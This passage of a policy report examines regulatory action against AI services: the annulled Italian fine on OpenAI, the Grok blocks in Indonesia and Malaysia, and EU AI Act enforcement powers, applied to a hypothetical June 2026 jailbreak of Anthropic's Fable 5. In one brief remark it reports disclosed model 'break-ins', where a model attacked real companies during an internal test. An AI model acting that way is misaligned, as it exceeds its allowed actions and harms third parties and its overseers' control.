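The Garante was less successful when it tried to punish OpenAI. It opened penalty proceedings in January 2024, and on 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It alleged that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach, identify a legal basis before it began training, give people clear information, set up a system for verifying ages, or carry out the campaign required by condition 9. The Garante had let ChatGPT return before that campaign was due, so it could no longer make the service's return depend on it.

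Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026. A year earlier, the court had suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. Judge Damiana Colla based the annulment solely on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was the wrong authority.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened the penalty proceedings, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main establishment.

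The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that OpenAI had completed before that date, and it sent Ireland only the files on continuing infringements. Colla found no legal basis for this division. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. According to the Board, a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision. Colla added that the Garante's approach would force a court to decide what kind of infringement had taken place before it knew which authority could investigate it. The approach could also split one case between two authorities, as had happened here.

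PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The court also did not rule on the 2023 suspension, which OpenAI had not asked it to annul. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the fine was the only final penalty any European authority had imposed for ChatGPT's launch period. When the result became known in March, the Garante was waiting for the court's reasons before considering an appeal.

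The emergency order changed the product in a month, while the fine took 19 months and was later overturned. The judgment leaves room for another emergency order, because Colla named Article 66 of the GDPR among the exceptions to the one-stop shop. That article lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 two governments blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Indonesia acted first, on 10 January. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called such images serious violations of human rights and dignity, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok Over AI-Generated Deepfake Concerns* (2026). She also asked X, Musk's social media platform, to explain the harm caused by the use of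 Grok. She relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation on private operators of electronic systems, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*.

Malaysia followed a day later. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission had sent notices to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards and effective moderation, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). The commission cited section 233 of the country's communications act, which covers obscene material online. X Corp. replied on 7 and 9 January that users could report offending content.

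The regulator considered this inadequate because it did not address risks from Grok's design. A reporting button helps only after someone has made an image and someone else has noticed it, and by then the image may be circulating. The regulator called the block "preventive and proportionate" while legal proceedings continued (Michigan Public, 2026).

Each block applied to everyone in the country, regardless of their nationality or what they used Grok for. A student in Kuala Lumpur who asked it for help with an essay lost access along with the people making the images. The governments' orders named only Grok, not all of X.

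| | Indonesia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the block | 10 January | 11 January |
| What X Corp. offered | A written plan with stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and procedures for incidents | Confirmation, after a meeting on 21 January, that the required safeguards were in place |
| Return of access | Conditional, from 1 February | 23 January |
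| Length | 22 days | 12 days |
| Terms afterwards | The ministry keeps checking and may block Grok again | The regulator keeps monitoring and will act on violations |

On 14 January, X had already promised worldwide measures to stop Grok from undressing images of real people and limited image creation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, according to LexisNexis' *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). California's attorney general had opened an investigation by then, so the two blocks were only part of the pressure on Musk's companies. Requiring a subscription makes users easier to identify but doesn't prevent them from making abusive images.

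The regulators relied heavily on X's assurances. Malaysia restored access after considering the company's explanations and "initial confirmation", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia accepted a plan that X had yet to carry out in full. Polri's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp's Compliance Commitment* (2026), on the Indonesian police's news site, describes the restored access as a form of law enforcement under constant evaluation. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, told ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* that the plan was "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". Neither government is known to have published a detailed list of conditions like the Garante's, so outsiders could not tell whether X had kept its promises.

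The European Commission chose to investigate the chatbot Grok instead of blocking it. On 26 January it opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform.

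### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU also regulates AI models directly through the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. These models can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

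The Act avoids two arguments that arose in the other cases. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so there is no dispute between national authorities like the one that undid the Italian fine. The Act also treats offering a model through an API as placing it on the market, so the Commission would not face the difficulty Commerce had in arguing that using a hosted model is an export.

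Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can act without one. Under Article 89, companies that have built a model into their own products can complain about its provider.

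Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn the provider about fines for false or incomplete answers.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

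Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission may ask a provider to do three kinds of things:

- comply with its general duties, such as keeping technical documents
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The law explicitly requires a prior evaluation for the second kind of request but not for the third, even though the third is more drastic. On a literal reading, the Commission could ask for a withdrawal without having tested the model, as long as this was "necessary and appropriate". A provider would answer that EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and that the Commission can hardly justify a withdrawal without establishing the danger. An evaluation would make the request much easier to defend.

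"Withdraw" and "recall" come from the law on physical products, where a withdrawal stops further sales and a recall gets the product back from buyers. The Act defines both words for AI systems but not for models. The difference is small for a hosted model, since the provider does both when it stops answering requests from the EU. A recall of published weights would have little practical effect.

A provider can try to avoid such a request by offering commitments during the dialogue. If the commitments would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further reason to act. Such a decision would give a provider more certainty than Anthropic got in June, when Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider at any time. The law does not specify when the Commission may reopen a case closed this way. It also does not list breaking a commitment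 among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to treat the breach as an infringement of the Act in general.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Before acting, it must give the provider at least ten working days to comment. In an urgent case it may act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

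Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. At Anthropic's revenue rate of May 2026, 3% would be about $1.4 billion, but its actual maximum would have been lower because the law uses turnover from the previous financial year. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

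These fines give a "request" under Article 93 its force. The Commission cannot switch off a model on an American server, but it can use the fines to make continued sales in the EU very expensive.

### What the Commission has done since August

By early December 2026 the Commission was not known to have asked any provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, or to have fined any provider under Article 101. The procedure has many steps, and four months is a short time to complete them. The Commission may have taken some of the early steps without the public knowing, because it does not have to announce a request for information or a structured dialogue.

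The Commission may have had reason to ask questions, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their models' break-ins only weeks earlier. The Act seems to cover this kind of problem better than Anthropic's June commitments do, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. A model that attacks real companies during an internal test could therefore concern the Commission even before launch, although it is less clear how the Commission's powers would apply to a model not yet on the EU market.

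### The events of June under EU law

The Commission could not have used these powers in June 2026, because they took effect seven weeks after the American order. Suppose the powers had already been in effect, and that Amazon's chief executive had called the AI Office on Thursday 11 June. Fable 5 was on sale in the EU and was almost certainly a model with systemic risk.

| Step | What would happen | Time allowed |
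|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel describes the jailbreak and explains why it suspects a risk to the EU. The Commission could skip this step. | No fixed time |
| Information (Article 91) | Anthropic hands over the jailbreak report, its safeguard tests and its comparison with other models | Set by the Commission |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Testers repeat Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and on weaker models, and look for wider bypasses | No fixed time, but the AI Office must consult the Board first |
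| Dialogue (Article 93) | Anthropic offers its new classifier and closer monitoring | No fixed time |
| Measure (Article 93) | The Commission makes the offer binding, or asks for mitigation, restriction or withdrawal | At least ten working days for Anthropic to comment before a request for measures, unless the case is urgent |
| Fine (Article 101) | Only if Anthropic breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate | After preliminary findings and a hearing |

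The case would probably have depended on the evaluation. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Anthropic says that even its small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If the AI Office's testers had confirmed this, the help that Amazon's researchers obtained would not have been specific to an advanced model, and the legal case for withdrawing Fable 5 would have been weak. The Commission could still have worried that a refined version of the technique would unlock Mythos-level abilities, but the Act requires it to substantiate such a concern before it can demand mitigation.

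In an ordinary case, the Commission could not have acted as fast as Commerce did. If it had sent its reasons to Anthropic on Friday 12 June, the ten working days would have ended on Friday 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Fable 5 would have stayed online during those two weeks, and Anthropic could have worked on the repair. The delay would have suited customers if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, but it would have given attackers two more weeks to use a jailbreak that American officials feared was dangerous.

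Under the urgency exception, the Commission could in theory ask for a withdrawal on the day it learned of the problem and hear Anthropic afterwards. But it would still have to state its exact grounds in writing, and Anthropic could ask the EU's General Court to suspend the measure. The Commission would have found it hard to state those grounds on 12 June if all it had was a phone call and an unchecked report. It might more sensibly have used the first days to get access to the model and run the tests.

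A withdrawal would have applied to the EU market, so Anthropic could have blocked connections from the EU, as OpenAI had done for Italy, without needing to know anyone's nationality. Customers in Chicago or Tokyo would have kept Fable 5, and so would Anthropic's French engineers in California. The measure would also have done little to stop an attacker outside the EU from breaking into a European bank.

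Anthropic would have learned more than it did from Lutnick's letter, because it would have received the grounds for the measure and instructions on how to challenge it. The public might have learned very little, since Articles 90 to 94 do not require the Commission to publish an alert, a request or the commitments it accepts, and the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information. A hospital in Lyon could have lost its AI tool without an official explanation unless the Commission or Anthropic chose to give one. The Garante, acting under a different law, published all nine of its conditions in two languages.

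### Whether EU law allows trusted partners

Neither the Italian case nor the Grok blocks had a trusted-partner stage. One would have made little sense in Italy, because the Garante mainly objected to how OpenAI had collected training data, and limiting access to trusted users would not have changed that. Indonesia or Malaysia could have let selected companies use Grok for harmless work, but they had no pressing reason to, since nobody was relying on Grok to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

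The AI Act does not mention trusted partners, but it probably allows them. The Commission may ask a provider to "restrict" a model's availability, and limiting a model to vetted security teams restricts its availability without ending it. A provider could also propose such a limit. Anthropic might have offered to limit Mythos 5 to organisations that met published criteria, as in its later Cyber Verification Program, and the Commission could have made that offer binding. Anthropic would still have chosen the users, but it would have had to follow those criteria.

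A list of names drawn up by the Commission, like Lutnick's Annex A, would be harder to defend. EU institutions have to treat comparable companies alike unless they have a good reason not to, and a bank missing from the list could ask why its competitor was on it. But the bank might struggle to challenge the list in court, because the Commission would have addressed its request to the provider, and outsiders can usually challenge such a decision only if it affects them directly and individually.

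EU law also does little to help a European organisation get a model that its provider won't supply. Under Article 92, the AI Office can demand access to a model on the EU market to evaluate it, but it cannot use that access to search European hospitals' software for flaws, or give the access to an agency that would. Nothing in Articles 90 to 94 would have let the Commission shorten ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 by ordering Anthropic to provide it.
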